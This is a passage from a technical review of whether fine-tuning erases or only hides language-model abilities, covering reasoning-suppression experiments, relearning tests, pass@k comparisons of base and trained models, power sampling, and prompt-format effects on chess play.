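Sheikh then fine-tuned the base model for one epoch on 8,544 instructions with human-written answers, none of them chosen to teach mathematics. This training resembles the usual first step of chat fine-tuning. Forced accuracy went from 94.7% to 94.5%, well within the margin of error, so the training did no measurable harm to the model's reasoning once the block was open.

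Sheikh doesn't report the base model's free accuracy after that epoch, but does report it after a harsher stage of 20 updates on 640 of the same instructions at three times the learning rate. After that stage, none of the 9-billion-parameter models that Sheikh checked, including the base model, opened a reasoning block on its own. Their free accuracy fell to between 22.4% and 33.5%, while the base model's forced accuracy was 95.6%. An evaluator who let the base model answer freely would have recorded a loss of at least 41 points, but the ability was clearly suppressed, since starting the response with one marker recovered the whole loss.

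Other models did worse. The same harsh stage lowered the forced accuracy of a 35-billion-parameter base model from the same family from 96.0% to 48.1%. A single ordinary epoch lowered the forced accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, already a chat model, from 69.6% to 25.3% and its free accuracy from 69.5% to 27.3%. Opening a reasoning block did not help, perhaps because this model's chat format has no such block. Sheikh didn't test whether more training would restore either model, so the reasoning each one lost could be erased or hidden.

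### A model drilled on repeated solutions

Sheikh's main question was whether reasoning training survives a later round of instruction tuning. To find out, Sheikh collected the base model's own correct solutions to other problems and used them to train three copies of it with LoRA, for 140 updates of 32 solutions each:

- The drilled model saw 579 solutions about eight times each.
- The once-trained model saw 4,480 solutions to different problems, once each.
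- The fresh-solution model practised the drilled model's 579 problems equally often, but with a new correct solution nearly every time.

The base model could already write all these solutions, so the training taught little new mathematics. It mainly taught the copies to reason without being forced, and their free accuracy rose to about 95%. Each copy was then trained further on the same adapter, the small matrices that LoRA adds to a model. The table gives forced accuracy in percent. In the last column, the training data were puzzles with only their answers.

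| Model | Before | One epoch of instructions | Harsh stage, instructions | Harsh stage, bare answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 94.7 | 94.5 | 95.6 | 91.7 |
| Drilled | 95.4 | 86.0 | 59.3 | 22.5 |
| Once-trained | 94.6 | 94.8 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| Fresh-solution | 94.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 94.2 |

Only the drilled model lost much. The fresh-solution model practised the same few problems and was unharmed, so the damage came from repeating the same texts. The accuracy scores before the later training did not predict this damage.

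A low forced accuracy can still understate a model's ability, because opening the reasoning block makes the model start reasoning, but it may not continue. After the training on bare answers, about half of the drilled model's forced responses stopped within 100 tokens, and 97% ended the turn with the reasoning block still open.

Sheikh repeated the experiment with other problem sets and other random starting points, and the drilled model lost more than the once-trained one every time. But its extra loss after the harsh instruction stage ranged from 12.6 to 61.1 points, so Sheikh claims only the direction of the effect, not its size. The same pattern appeared in the 35-billion-parameter model and in a model from NVIDIA.

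### Recovery after five updates

Prompting brought back only part of the drilled model's reasoning. Whenever a response was very short or had no boxed answer, Sheikh added the word "Wait" and let the model continue. This removed 41% of the model's extra loss after the harsh instruction stage, but only 6.5% after training on bare answers. Blocking the tokens that end the model's turn did no better. Under a rule Sheikh set in advance, these results counted as a lost ability.

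Further training overturned that conclusion. Sheikh trained the damaged models on the base model's correct solutions to new problems and measured the share of the gap that closed after k updates:

R_k = (a_k − a_0) / (a_ref − a_0)

Here a_0 is the damaged model's accuracy, a_k is its accuracy after k updates, and a_ref is the accuracy of the once-trained model after the same harsh stage. After the instruction stage, the drilled model scored 59.3%. One update raised this to 84.7%, and five updates, or 160 solutions, raised it to 93.9%. The reference score was 94.7%, so R₅ was 34.6/35.4, or 0.98. After the training on bare answers, the drilled model scored 22.5%, and five updates raised this to 92.8%.

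The damaged models might have relearned the mathematics from the 160 solutions. As a control, Sheikh gave the once-trained model the same training, and its score moved by at most 0.6 points. That is weak evidence against relearning, because the once-trained model had little room to improve. In a more convincing control, Sheikh trained the damaged models on the base model's reasoning about ordinary chat prompts, only about 1 to 1.5% of which were worked math problems. After 20 updates, the two models scored 94.0% and 92.3%. A model could learn from those data to reason before answering, but it could learn little about solving competition problems. The students in the off-model SFT study also usually recovered after training on their own replies to chat prompts.

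### Protection from a new adapter

The drilled model also kept its forced accuracy when the later training started from a new adapter. Sheikh merged the old adapter into the model's weights and added a new one before the epoch of instructions. Forced accuracy then went from 95.7% to 96.2%, whereas it had fallen by 9.4 points when training continued with the old adapter.

The arithmetic of LoRA suggests a reason. A small update changes the adapter's correction, BA, by about

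B ΔA + ΔB A

Larger adapter matrices make each update move the model's weights further. Drilling had made B about twice as large as in the once-trained model, and later updates moved the drilled model's weights about 1.6 times as far. A new adapter starts with B at zero, regardless of how the model was trained before.

This can't be the whole explanation, because even with a new adapter, the harsh instruction stage lowered the drilled model to 86.4%, while the once-trained model kept 95.1%. That result comes from one run, but it suggests that training on repeated solutions also makes the merged weights more fragile.

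### High accuracy when the reasoning is present

*Reasoning-Trace Collapse* found a similar split between reasoning less often and reasoning worse. The researchers took four models already trained to reason and fine-tuned each on about 2,700 chemistry questions, whose answers included explanations but no separate reasoning. They then measured how often each model wrote a valid trace (a complete, non-empty block of reasoning) and how accurate it was when it did.

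Qwen3-8B, trained with empty reasoning blocks, wrote a valid trace for 60% of 256 GSM8K problems. Its accuracy was 98% on those problems and 80% overall. Its accuracy without a valid trace must therefore have been about

(0.80 − 0.60 × 0.98) / 0.40 = 0.53

The model still scored 98% when it reasoned, but it was not forced to reason on every problem. It may have kept writing traces mainly for the easier ones, which would inflate the score. Opening the reasoning block on every problem, as Sheikh did, would remove this bias.

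The layout of the training examples had a large effect. A Llama model fine-tuned on solutions from DeepSeek R1 wrote valid traces for all the GSM8K problems after training on examples with empty reasoning blocks, but for only 58% after training on examples without the blocks. For Qwen3-8B, leaving the block out was safer. An empty block contains no mathematics, so such differences are more likely to come from a change in the model's default behavior than from a loss of skill.

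Missing traces do not fully explain one result. When the researchers excluded the empty block from the loss, the Llama model kept more of its traces on GSM8K, but its accuracy fell even on problems where the trace was valid. On chemistry, two of the models stopped producing valid traces entirely while their scores rose to between 50% and 57%, so a tester who looked only at the answers would have missed the change.

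### Earlier accounts: thin wrappers and a wrong guess about the task

The idea that fine-tuning hides abilities is older than these experiments. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) argued that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around an existing ability. They trained small models to count how often a letter such as "a" appears in a string, then fine-tuned them to count "b". In some of the fine-tuning data, the count of "b" was always one more than the count of "a". A model could therefore keep counting "a" and learn only a wrapper that adds one.

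Removing 5 to 15 neurons from such a model restored its old accuracy. The team chose those neurons because removing them helped with the old task, but deleting a few neurons is unlikely to teach a model to count, so the ability was probably still there. The evidence for this was clearest when the fine-tuning used a small learning rate. A larger rate sometimes changed the underlying computation too.

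Jain and colleagues also retrained the models on the old task and compared them with a control that had never learned it. The control needed about 4,500 updates to reach perfect accuracy, while models that had learned both letters well in pretraining needed only 100 to 1,000. Models that had barely seen the second letter needed about 3,000, only a third fewer than the control.

In a more realistic test, the team took models that wrote simple stories and fine-tuned them to stop including plot twists. When the team trained them to write twists again, their loss fell within 30 to 300 updates to a level that a control model pretrained without twists never reached. The counts of stories with twists are weaker evidence. Two of the fine-tuned models and the control all started with twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 updates, the two models had reached 56% and 44%, and the control 31%. Nearly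 all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on 16 stories. In that case, 56% would be nine stories and 31% would be five.

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) offered an explanation that gives the prompt a larger role. On their account, a model in effect guesses from the prompt which task it faces, and fine-tuning shifts that guess towards the tasks in the new data. A different prompt can shift the guess back and restore the old behaviour. One way to write this is

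P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(task | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, task)

where the sum runs over the possible tasks. Fine-tuning could change the first factor and leave the second alone. Suppose that a model solves 95% of problems when it treats them as calling for written reasoning and 25% when it treats them as calling for a quick reply. If the first kind of treatment falls from 70% of cases to none, accuracy drops from 74% to 25%, although the model is as good at each task as before. These numbers are invented, but they are close to what happened to Sheikh's base model in the harsh instruction stage. Opening the reasoning block would then work by telling the model which task it faces. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites Kotha and colleagues' result as one reason why a single accuracy score cannot distinguish erased knowledge from hidden knowledge.

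### Evidence from internal features

Researchers can also look for a missing ability inside the network. They often describe the network's activity in terms of features, which are patterns that tend to appear when the text has a recognisable property. In 2025, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* used a crosscoder to compare features before and after SFT. A crosscoder separates the features two models share from those found in only one.

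SFT repurposed shared features for reasoning and suppressed features that only the base model used. When the researchers blocked training from changing the shared features, the reasoning disappeared. When they protected the base-only features instead, the reasoning survived, so it did not depend on suppressing those features. But the training data in this study were chains of thought, and the model lost general performance while its reasoning improved. The study is evidence that SFT can suppress features, but not that chat fine-tuning suppresses those used for reasoning.

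Other work has found parts of reasoning already present in base models. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* examined nine base models and the reasoning models made from them. The researchers added signals to a base model's internal activity to trigger particular reasoning behaviours at suitable moments. This recovered about 76% of the gap between the base and reasoning models for reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning, but only 11% for those trained with SFT on another model's reasoning. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Mechanisms in Base Models* traced one such behaviour, backtracking from an unpromising step, partly to a pattern in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Both results make it plausible that a chat model could leave such mechanisms unused, but neither study tested a chat model that had lost reasoning.

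### How much relearning counts as recovery

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives a standard for developers who want to remove a dangerous capability. Restoring it should cost about as much as creating it in a model that never had it. Written as a ratio, the same comparison can test whether an ability that returned had only been suppressed:

r = training needed to restore the ability / training needed to teach it to a comparable model that never had it

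A value of r near 0 suggests suppression and a value near 1 suggests erasure, but there is no agreed cutoff between them. Sheikh set a threshold in advance, recovery of three quarters of the gap within five updates, but could not calculate r because that would require a second Qwen model with the same general training and no ability to solve such problems.

Teaching the base model a skill it lacked gives a rough idea of how many updates learning from scratch takes. Sheikh trained it to multiply five-digit numbers in base 7 within 2,048 tokens, which it had managed on only 0.2% of problems. After 140 updates on worked solutions, the best of the three training methods reached 66.3%. That is far more than the five updates needed to recover the lost algebra, although the two tasks differ. After the harsh instruction stage, all three models solved less than 0.5% of the multiplication problems.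 Sheikh didn't try to restore the skill, so nobody knows whether it was erased or hidden.

*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) included the control that Sheikh lacked, comparing models that had lost a skill with models that had never learned it. In small chess models, the skill was making legal moves when the king is in check. From the same starting score, the untaught models needed 5 to 20 times as many training tokens as the models that had lost the skill, which puts r between 0.05 and 0.2. In models trained on web text, the skill was matching verbs to their subjects, and the untaught models needed only 0.8 to 2.7 times as many tokens, which puts r between about 0.4 and more than 1. Ordinary text may teach so much grammar indirectly that even an untaught model picks up the rest quickly, in which case fast learning is only weak evidence that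 a model once had the skill.

Testing on new questions is another common control, and it works better for facts than for reasoning. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 updates on a new one. The researchers then retrained the model on half of the old data, which excluded everything in the test, and accuracy returned to nearly 100%. They could still restore it to 96% at the end of training on the new task. Learning one isolated fact doesn't teach a model another, so the model must have kept the tested facts. Practice on one algebra problem, however, can teach a method that solves the next, so recovery on new problems is weaker evidence that a model kept its reasoning ability.

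Retraining is a better test of whether a skill survived when the training data do not contain that skill, so Sheikh's chat prompts matter more than the 160 solutions. In a similar test on the chess models, the researchers made some of them unlearn how to respond to check, then resumed training without any examples of check. Within 12 updates, those models' scores on the skill rose to between 0.81 and 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same training changed the score by less than 0.03 in models that had never learned the skill.

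Different tests can still disagree. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, taught two small models the birthplaces of invented people and then applied methods meant to remove those facts. Kaleem also built versions that were certain to contain the facts and versions that had never seen them. Relearning speed could tell these versions apart, and so could linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In the models that had gone through the removal methods, the probes found no more than in a model that had never seen the facts, yet these models relearned the facts faster than such a model did. One relearned them faster than the original model that still knew them, so relearning speed can't measure how much of an ability remains.

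Whether an ability is hidden or erased can also depend on how long the fine-tuning lasts. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, pretrained small models on an artificial grammar and fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules in their output, but they could still interpret them in a prompt. The ability to interpret them faded only after orders of magnitude more training. A bilingual model showed a similar delay when fine-tuned on one of its languages.

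The time until the behaviour stopped was proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, and the time until the internal representation decayed was proportional to 1/η². With a learning rate ten times lower, the behaviour would take ten times as long to stop and the representation a hundred times as long to decay. If chat fine-tuning of large models follows the same pattern, a short run at a low learning rate is much more likely to hide an ability than to erase it.

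## What repeated sampling shows about base models

Sheikh recovered lost reasoning by changing the prompt or retraining the model. Repeated sampling, scored with pass@k, can reveal hidden ability without either change. Base models that do badly with one attempt often catch up with their fine-tuned versions over many attempts, and sometimes overtake them.

The usual explanation is that fine-tuning concentrates probability on fewer solution paths. Pretraining text contains good and bad ways of answering a question, and a base model gives some probability to many of them. After fine-tuning, the model succeeds more often on its first attempt when the favoured paths work, but it is even less likely to sample a rare approach that would have worked when they fail.

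### Two curves that cross

Suppose a test has one easy problem and one hard one. On each attempt, a base model solves the easy problem with probability 0.3 and the hard one with probability 0.05. After fine-tuning, these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.002. If attempts are independent, a model with probability p of success solves a problem within k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Averaging over the two problems gives these scores:

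| Attempts (k) | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5% | 45.1% |
| 4 | 47.3% | 50.4% |
| 5 | 52.9% | 50.5% |
| 10 | 68.7% | 51.0% |
| 100 | 99.7% | 59.1% |

The fine-tuned model scores higher with up to four attempts, after which the base model does. But the fine-tuned model would still have an 86% chance of solving the hard problem at least once in 1,000 attempts, so a large gap at pass@100 does not show that fine-tuning erased any ability.

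The curves can cross only if the test has more than one problem, as Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*. On a single problem, the model with the higher p leads at every k. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, derive a limit that depends on how p varies between problems. If m is the average of p and v is its variance, then for k of at least 2

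average pass@k ≤ 1 − [(1 − m)² + v]^(k/2)

This limit rises with m and falls with v, which increases when a model becomes almost certain to solve some problems and almost certain to fail others. In the example, fine-tuning raises m from 0.175 to 0.451 but also v from 0.016 to 0.202.

### Changing only the first token

Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, found reasoning in base models by changing how an answer begins. Their prompt contained only the question and a cue for an answer, with no worked examples and no request for reasoning. The method takes the ten most probable first tokens and continues each one with greedy decoding. It then measures the model's confidence in each of the ten final answers:

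Δ = average of (p₁ − p₂) over the tokens of the final answer

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely tokens at each position. The method returns the answer with the highest Δ, so it needs no answer key, unlike pass@10.

One question is about the total price of 16 glasses, where every second glass costs 60% of the regular $5 price. Greedy decoding from the base version of Google's PaLM 2 Large gave $60, with a Δ of 0.029. The answer that began with the tenth most likely token worked through the discount and reached the correct total of $64, with a Δ of 0.994.

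On GSM8K, this branching method raised PaLM's score from 34.8% to 63.2%, close to the 67.8% of its instruction-tuned version. Taking a majority vote over ten ordinary samples gave only 40.6%, because the model nearly always started with a direct answer. Munjal and colleagues used the same kind of branching for their base models but not their chat models.

Instruction tuning made reasoning easier to find in these models. Worked solutions mostly appeared among the first few branches, so looking at more branches helped less. Wang and Zhou note that the tuning data contained many chains of thought, so the result may not hold for chat data with short answers. The tuned models still sometimes answered without reasoning, and branching raised the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B's score from 31.2% to 38.2%.

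Branching does not reveal everything a base model can do. PaLM 2 Large scored 75.1% when asked to think step by step. On artificial tasks such as tracking a series of coin flips, the models struggled to produce correct reasoning when a solution needed three or more steps.

The first word of an answer also matters on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, a version of Qwen3-4B-Base trained with reinforcement learning consistently began its AIME answers with "Alright". Forcing the base model to begin with that word raised its pass@1 on 120 problems from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from training. Its pass@16 rose from 30% to 35%.

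### Reinforcement learning and the crossing curves

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether RLVR gives a model new solutions or only makes it produce existing ones more often. For mathematics, they compared Llama 3.1 8B and four Qwen2.5 base models with versions that other teams had trained with RLVR. The six tests included GSM8K, MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. The models wrote 128 answers per problem on most tests and 1,024 on AIME and AMC. Both versions of each model were run with the same sampling settings and the same prompt, which contained no worked examples.

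The trained models led with one attempt, but after tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and then usually overtook them. On Minerva, a test of quantitative reasoning, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Two other trained models started nearly 30 points ahead on AIME and still fell behind.

To see how the gap develops, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those problems and on 821 new ones. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in each set.

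| Training updates | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training quadrupled the single-attempt score on its own problems while slowly reducing the share that the model could solve at all within 256 attempts.

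On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues also found that, on two AIME problems, the base model assigned the trained model's solutions about the same probability as the likelier of its own. They conclude from this evidence that current reinforcement learning lets a model reach correct answers in fewer attempts but adds no new ones. Raising the chance of success from 5% to 50%, for example, cuts the average number of attempts from 20 to 2.

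The trained model's less random output explains only part of the narrowing. Yue and colleagues raised the model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's. This improved its pass@k slightly, but the base model still did better.

### Lucky guesses and exceptions

Lucky guesses may have raised the base models' scores on MedCalc, and they could do the same on AIME. A program that guessed at random among the 1,000 possible AIME answers would have a 64% chance of getting a problem right at least once in 1,024 tries (1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴).

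Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME, they first removed problems that a model could sometimes guess without any reasoning. Of the six remaining problems they could judge, the base model had valid solutions for five and the trained model for four. So luck is unlikely to explain the whole result, but six problems are too few to measure how much luck contributed.

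Lucky guesses are less of a concern in programming, where an answer must pass a series of tests, and the curves crossed there too. However, those experiments started from models that had already had instruction tuning or SFT on reasoning, so they provide little evidence about base models.

The team's own data also include cases where the base model does not overtake the trained ones. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B solved 96.2% of the problems within 256 attempts, while versions trained with six reinforcement learning methods solved between 96.4% and 97.4%. Those gaps are only one to six problems, and longer training with one of the methods lowered the trained model's score to 95.4%. In a sample of programming problems, a trained model solved one that its starting model never did.

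SFT on a stronger model's solutions was a clearer exception. Yue and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on solutions from R1, and it scored well above its base model across the whole range of k. Unlike reinforcement learning on a model's own answers, this training can show the model solutions it would almost never write itself.

### Hard problems that the base models did not reach

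In *Beyond Compression*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found much larger gains of this kind. They tested models on 40 AMC problems and 60 AIME problems from 2025 and 2026. They fine-tuned Qwen3 base models on solutions from DeepSeek R1, and also tested Alibaba's own fine-tuned versions. Alibaba had trained those versions without reinforcement learning, first on a larger model's solutions and then on their own answers, with the larger model's token probabilities as the target.

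Each problem got up to 224 attempts: 48 with the original wording, 48 across three paraphrases, 48 across three versions with different numbers, and 80 across translations into five languages. The table shows the percentage of problems solved. The 1-attempt and 48-attempt scores use only the original wording.

| Model | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 48 | AIME, 224 | AMC, 1 attempt | AMC, 224 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
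| Qwen3-4B, base | 2.5 | 27 | 47 | 22.4 | 100 |
| Qwen3-4B, SFT on R1 solutions | 22.7 | 62 | 77 | 62.8 | 98 |
| Qwen3-4B, released | 55.6 | 83 | 90 | 87.6 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 2.9 | 27 | 55 | 27.7 | 98 |
| Qwen3-8B, SFT on R1 solutions | 28.6 | 72 | 83 | 73.2 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B, released | 57.2 | 83 | 90 | 88.2 | 100 |

On AMC, the base and fine-tuned models both reach nearly 100%, so the test is too easy to show whether training added solutions. On AIME, the fine-tuned models remain far ahead after 224 attempts. The gaps between the base and SFT models, 30 and 28 points, are too large to attribute to the small sample of 60 problems.

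The gap was already there in the 48 attempts at the original wording, so pooling the reworded and translated problems didn't create it. Luck can't explain it either, because the smaller base model had more chances to be right by accident and still solved fewer problems. Across all 100 problems, it gave an average of 26 different final answers in 48 attempts, while its SFT version gave 8 and the released version gave 2.

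Li and colleagues describe these scores as ceilings, but the base models' AIME scores were still rising as the number of attempts grew, and they might catch up with the trained models' scores after thousands more attempts. The result shows that training made many solutions possible to find in a practical number of attempts, but not that the base models had no chance of producing them.

This is compatible with what Yue and colleagues found, because the Qwen3 models in this study learned from stronger models. Li and colleagues also tested one model trained with reinforcement learning, a version of DeepSeek-Math 7B. It solved 37% of the AIME problems within 224 attempts, compared with 15% for its base model and 45% for their own SFT version. The gap between 37% and 45% could be due to chance. DeepSeek had applied SFT before reinforcement learning, so the gain over the base model may come from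 either stage.

Reinforcement learning may add abilities in other settings. Li and colleagues cite *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), a controlled study in which models trained with reinforcement learning learned to combine existing skills into new ones.

### Overconfidence after supervised fine-tuning

SFT can also make answers less varied. Chen, Raventós and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3 8B on 12,000 MATH problems, using final answers without written steps. They tested the model on 500 other problems after each pass through the data.

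| Passes through the data | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@4,000 (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 30.0 | 65.2 | 82.5 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 31.4 | 64.5 | 80.0 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 28.7 | 54.5 | 79.2 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 22.9 | 44.5 | 63.0 |

The standard loss, −log p, keeps pushing up the probability of the training answer, even when it is already high. The model learns to be confident, and on new problems it is often confident in a wrong answer, which it then repeats across samples. Replacing the loss with −log(1 − (1 − p)^N), which almost stops pushing up an answer's probability once it passes about 1/N, limited this overconfidence and improved scores at large k.

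A model that writes no steps probably gets many of its correct answers at large k by guessing, so these falls may reflect a narrower range of guesses more than weaker reasoning. The effect was much milder when the training data included written solutions. Pass@64 rose from 51.2% after one epoch to 61.7% after three, then fell to 60.9% after five. With the new loss, pass@64 reached 64.3%, but pass@1 was 7.8% instead of 9.9%.

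Dang and colleagues found the same narrowing in small models that they fine-tuned on worked solutions. As training continued, each model settled not just on one answer per problem but on nearly the same solution every time. Raising the temperature brought back variety at the cost of single-attempt accuracy. Averaging two sets of weights worked better:

w = ½ w_early + ½ w_late

w_early comes from the end of the first pass and w_late from a later point. The averaged model recovered almost all the lost pass@k and also had a higher pass@1 than the later model. Because the average brings back information from the earlier weights, this recovery does not prove that the later model had kept its rarer solutions.

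The team also analysed reinforcement learning in a simplified case with several equally good strategies. Without a KL penalty, the model always ends up using only one of them. Whichever strategy it happens to use more often earns more reward, so training makes the model use it even more.

### Getting a better answer from one attempt

Pass@k counts a correct answer even if nobody could pick it out from the wrong ones. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) avoids this problem by improving the single answer that a base model returns. Its method, power sampling, raises the probability of each whole answer to a power α, which makes likely answers much more likely.

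Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which adjusts one token at a time. Suppose token A leads to one complete answer with probability 0.4, and token B leads to three answers with probability 0.2 each. The token probabilities are then 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B. A temperature of 0.5 squares them, which favours B by 0.36 to 0.16. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers instead gives A a weight of 0.16 and B a weight of 3 × 0.04 = 0.12, which favours A. Power sampling can therefore favour a first step that leads to one likely answer over a step that leads to several less likely ones.

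No one can list every possible answer, so the method approximates this by revising a draft. It picks a random position in the draft x, writes a new continuation to get x′, and keeps the new version with probability

min{ 1, [p(x′)^α q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α q(x′ | x)] }

where q(x′ | x) is the chance of proposing x′ when the draft is x. The procedure uses no answer key and no training, but it generated nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

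Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% on MATH-500 with ordinary sampling, 69.0% at a low temperature, 74.8% with power sampling and 78.5% after reinforcement learning. Lowering the temperature therefore produced about two thirds of the gain that reinforcement learning did. Part of the gain from reinforcement learning on this test seems to come from producing more often the answers that were already likely under the base model.

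*What RL Brings to Reasoning* repeated the method with Qwen3 base models on harder problems from AIME and found no consistent advantage over greedy decoding. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

A different intervention in that study came much closer to the accuracy of reinforcement learning. Where the base and trained models differed on the most likely token, the researchers used the trained model's token. Elsewhere, they sampled from the base model. Using the trained model's token at about 4% of positions raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model. At 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%. A model can therefore gain most of the accuracy without losing as much variety, although this method has to run both models at every step.

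### What this implies for chat fine-tuning

Most of this evidence concerns training for reasoning or SFT on mathematics, not chat fine-tuning. In most of these studies, training improved the first attempt, and any loss appeared only at large k. The losses described in earlier sections often appeared in a single answer, so they need a further explanation.

Concentrating probability on a bad path, such as answering without reasoning, can lower a model's single-attempt score. Fine-tuning on chat data full of short answers could have that effect. Repeated sampling might then miss the model's ability to reason, because nearly every sample would skip the reasoning, as happened when Sheikh's models stopped opening a reasoning block on their own.

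Chat fine-tuning may also make rare solutions rarer, since SFT uses the same loss for every subject and RLHF also favours some answers over others. None of these studies isolates that effect, but they show that a base model's score on one attempt can greatly understate its ability. Li and colleagues' results also show that a base model's pass@k is not an upper limit for models built from it.

### When pass@k is the right measure

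Pass@k is a suitable metric when a program can check the answers, or when many attempts take few resources and failures do no harm. A proof that passes a proof checker is just as valid after 4,000 failed attempts. Similarly, someone searching for a software flaw may need only one success if failed attempts go unnoticed.

Pass@k is a poor measure when a user gets one answer and can't check it. If a model gives the right drug dose in 5% of its answers, its pass@100 is above 99%, but a patient who asks once will probably get a wrong dose. Taking the most common answer helps only if the model gives the correct answer more often than any other. For the base version of Qwen3-4B, the most common answer made up 20% of the 48 attempts on average, compared with 70% for the released version.

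Pass@k also does not measure reliability. Li and colleagues gave the models three paraphrases of each problem and 16 attempts at each paraphrase. The 4-billion-parameter base model solved at least one paraphrase for 53% of the problems but all three for only 26%. For the released version, the figures were 89% and 84%.

Models given the same number of attempts can use different numbers of tokens. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, the base model's answers averaged 3,248 tokens and the trained model's 6,504, so the same token budget would allow the base model about twice as many attempts. If checking an answer takes an expert an hour, however, the number of attempts matters more than the number of tokens.

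An evaluator who uses pass@k to judge ability should report the score at several values of k, since a single value can favour either model. It also helps to report the score that random guessing would earn, which is about 20% for AIME at 224 attempts, and to read some of the solutions to problems the model rarely solves.

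## Chess and the effect of the chat format

Chess is probably the best-known case of a chat model seeming to lack an ability that a plainer prompt could bring out. Much of the evidence comes from blog posts and informal tests, and OpenAI has not published the data behind the models involved.

### A completion model that could play

Slatton (2023) tried to get GPT-4 to play chess and expected a rating of about 1000 Elo. Even with descriptions of the board and chain of thought, GPT-4 lost badly to an engine that looked only one move ahead. On 18 September 2023, Slatton reported that a new OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, played at about 1800 Elo, roughly the level of a good club player.

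Elo ratings predict results. A player rated R who meets an opponent rated S has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − R)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76.

The new model beat the chess engine Stockfish at a setting that Slatton rated at 1700, lost respectably at 2000, and never attempted an illegal move. The 1800 figure is rough because sources disagree about how strong Stockfish's weaker settings are. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) cites an estimate of about 1700 from Acher's *Debunking the Chessboard*, an attempt to reproduce Slatton's result.

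OpenAI had tuned gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct to follow instructions, as Carlini (2023) explains in *Playing chess with large language models*, so it was not a base model. Slatton called it a "pure completion model" and blamed the earlier failures on RLHF in the chat models. But "completion" describes how people used the model, which was to supply plain text, without a chat template, for it to continue. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) drew the opposite conclusion, crediting the good play to instruction tuning. Neither conclusion follows, because the strong model and the weak ones had all been through post-training.

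### Why a game record suits a language model

Websites and databases contain huge numbers of chess games in Portable Game Notation (PGN). A PGN file starts with a header that gives the players' names and ratings and the game's result, followed by a numbered list of moves. If the text ends at "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3.", the only natural continuation is a move by White. If most recorded games are between competent players, the most likely continuation is usually a decent move.

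Carlini gave the model this kind of text, adding the opponent's reply each time and asking for the next few tokens. In at least a few thousand moves, the model never produced an invalid one. It came closest when an opponent castled kingside, written "O-O", and the model continued with "-O", which changed the move to queenside castling.

The model was predicting how a document would continue, not choosing moves to win. When Carlini's prompt began with White moving the king out on move two, a well-known joke opening, the model played the same bad move for Black, as people playing the joke often do.

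A chat request for a move may contain instructions, conversation and markers between the moves, none of which appear in an ordinary game record. The model has to connect the request to training games written in another form. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, a 2023 post, shows how much the format of the request can affect play. In ordinary conversation, the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT could not find a legal move by move 8 of one game and move 14 of another. With a prompt that called it a grandmaster and repeated the full list of moves every turn, it usually played legally for 20 to 30 moves, at an estimated 1000 Elo. It checkmated Stockfish at its weakest setting in 22 moves.

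These were only a handful of games, but the weights were presumably the same with both prompts. The post suggests that the full list of moves helped because it resembled the records in the training data. A board description did not help in the same way. When a commenter used FEN, a compact code for the current position, the model made its first illegal move on move 7.

### Does it help to name a strong player?

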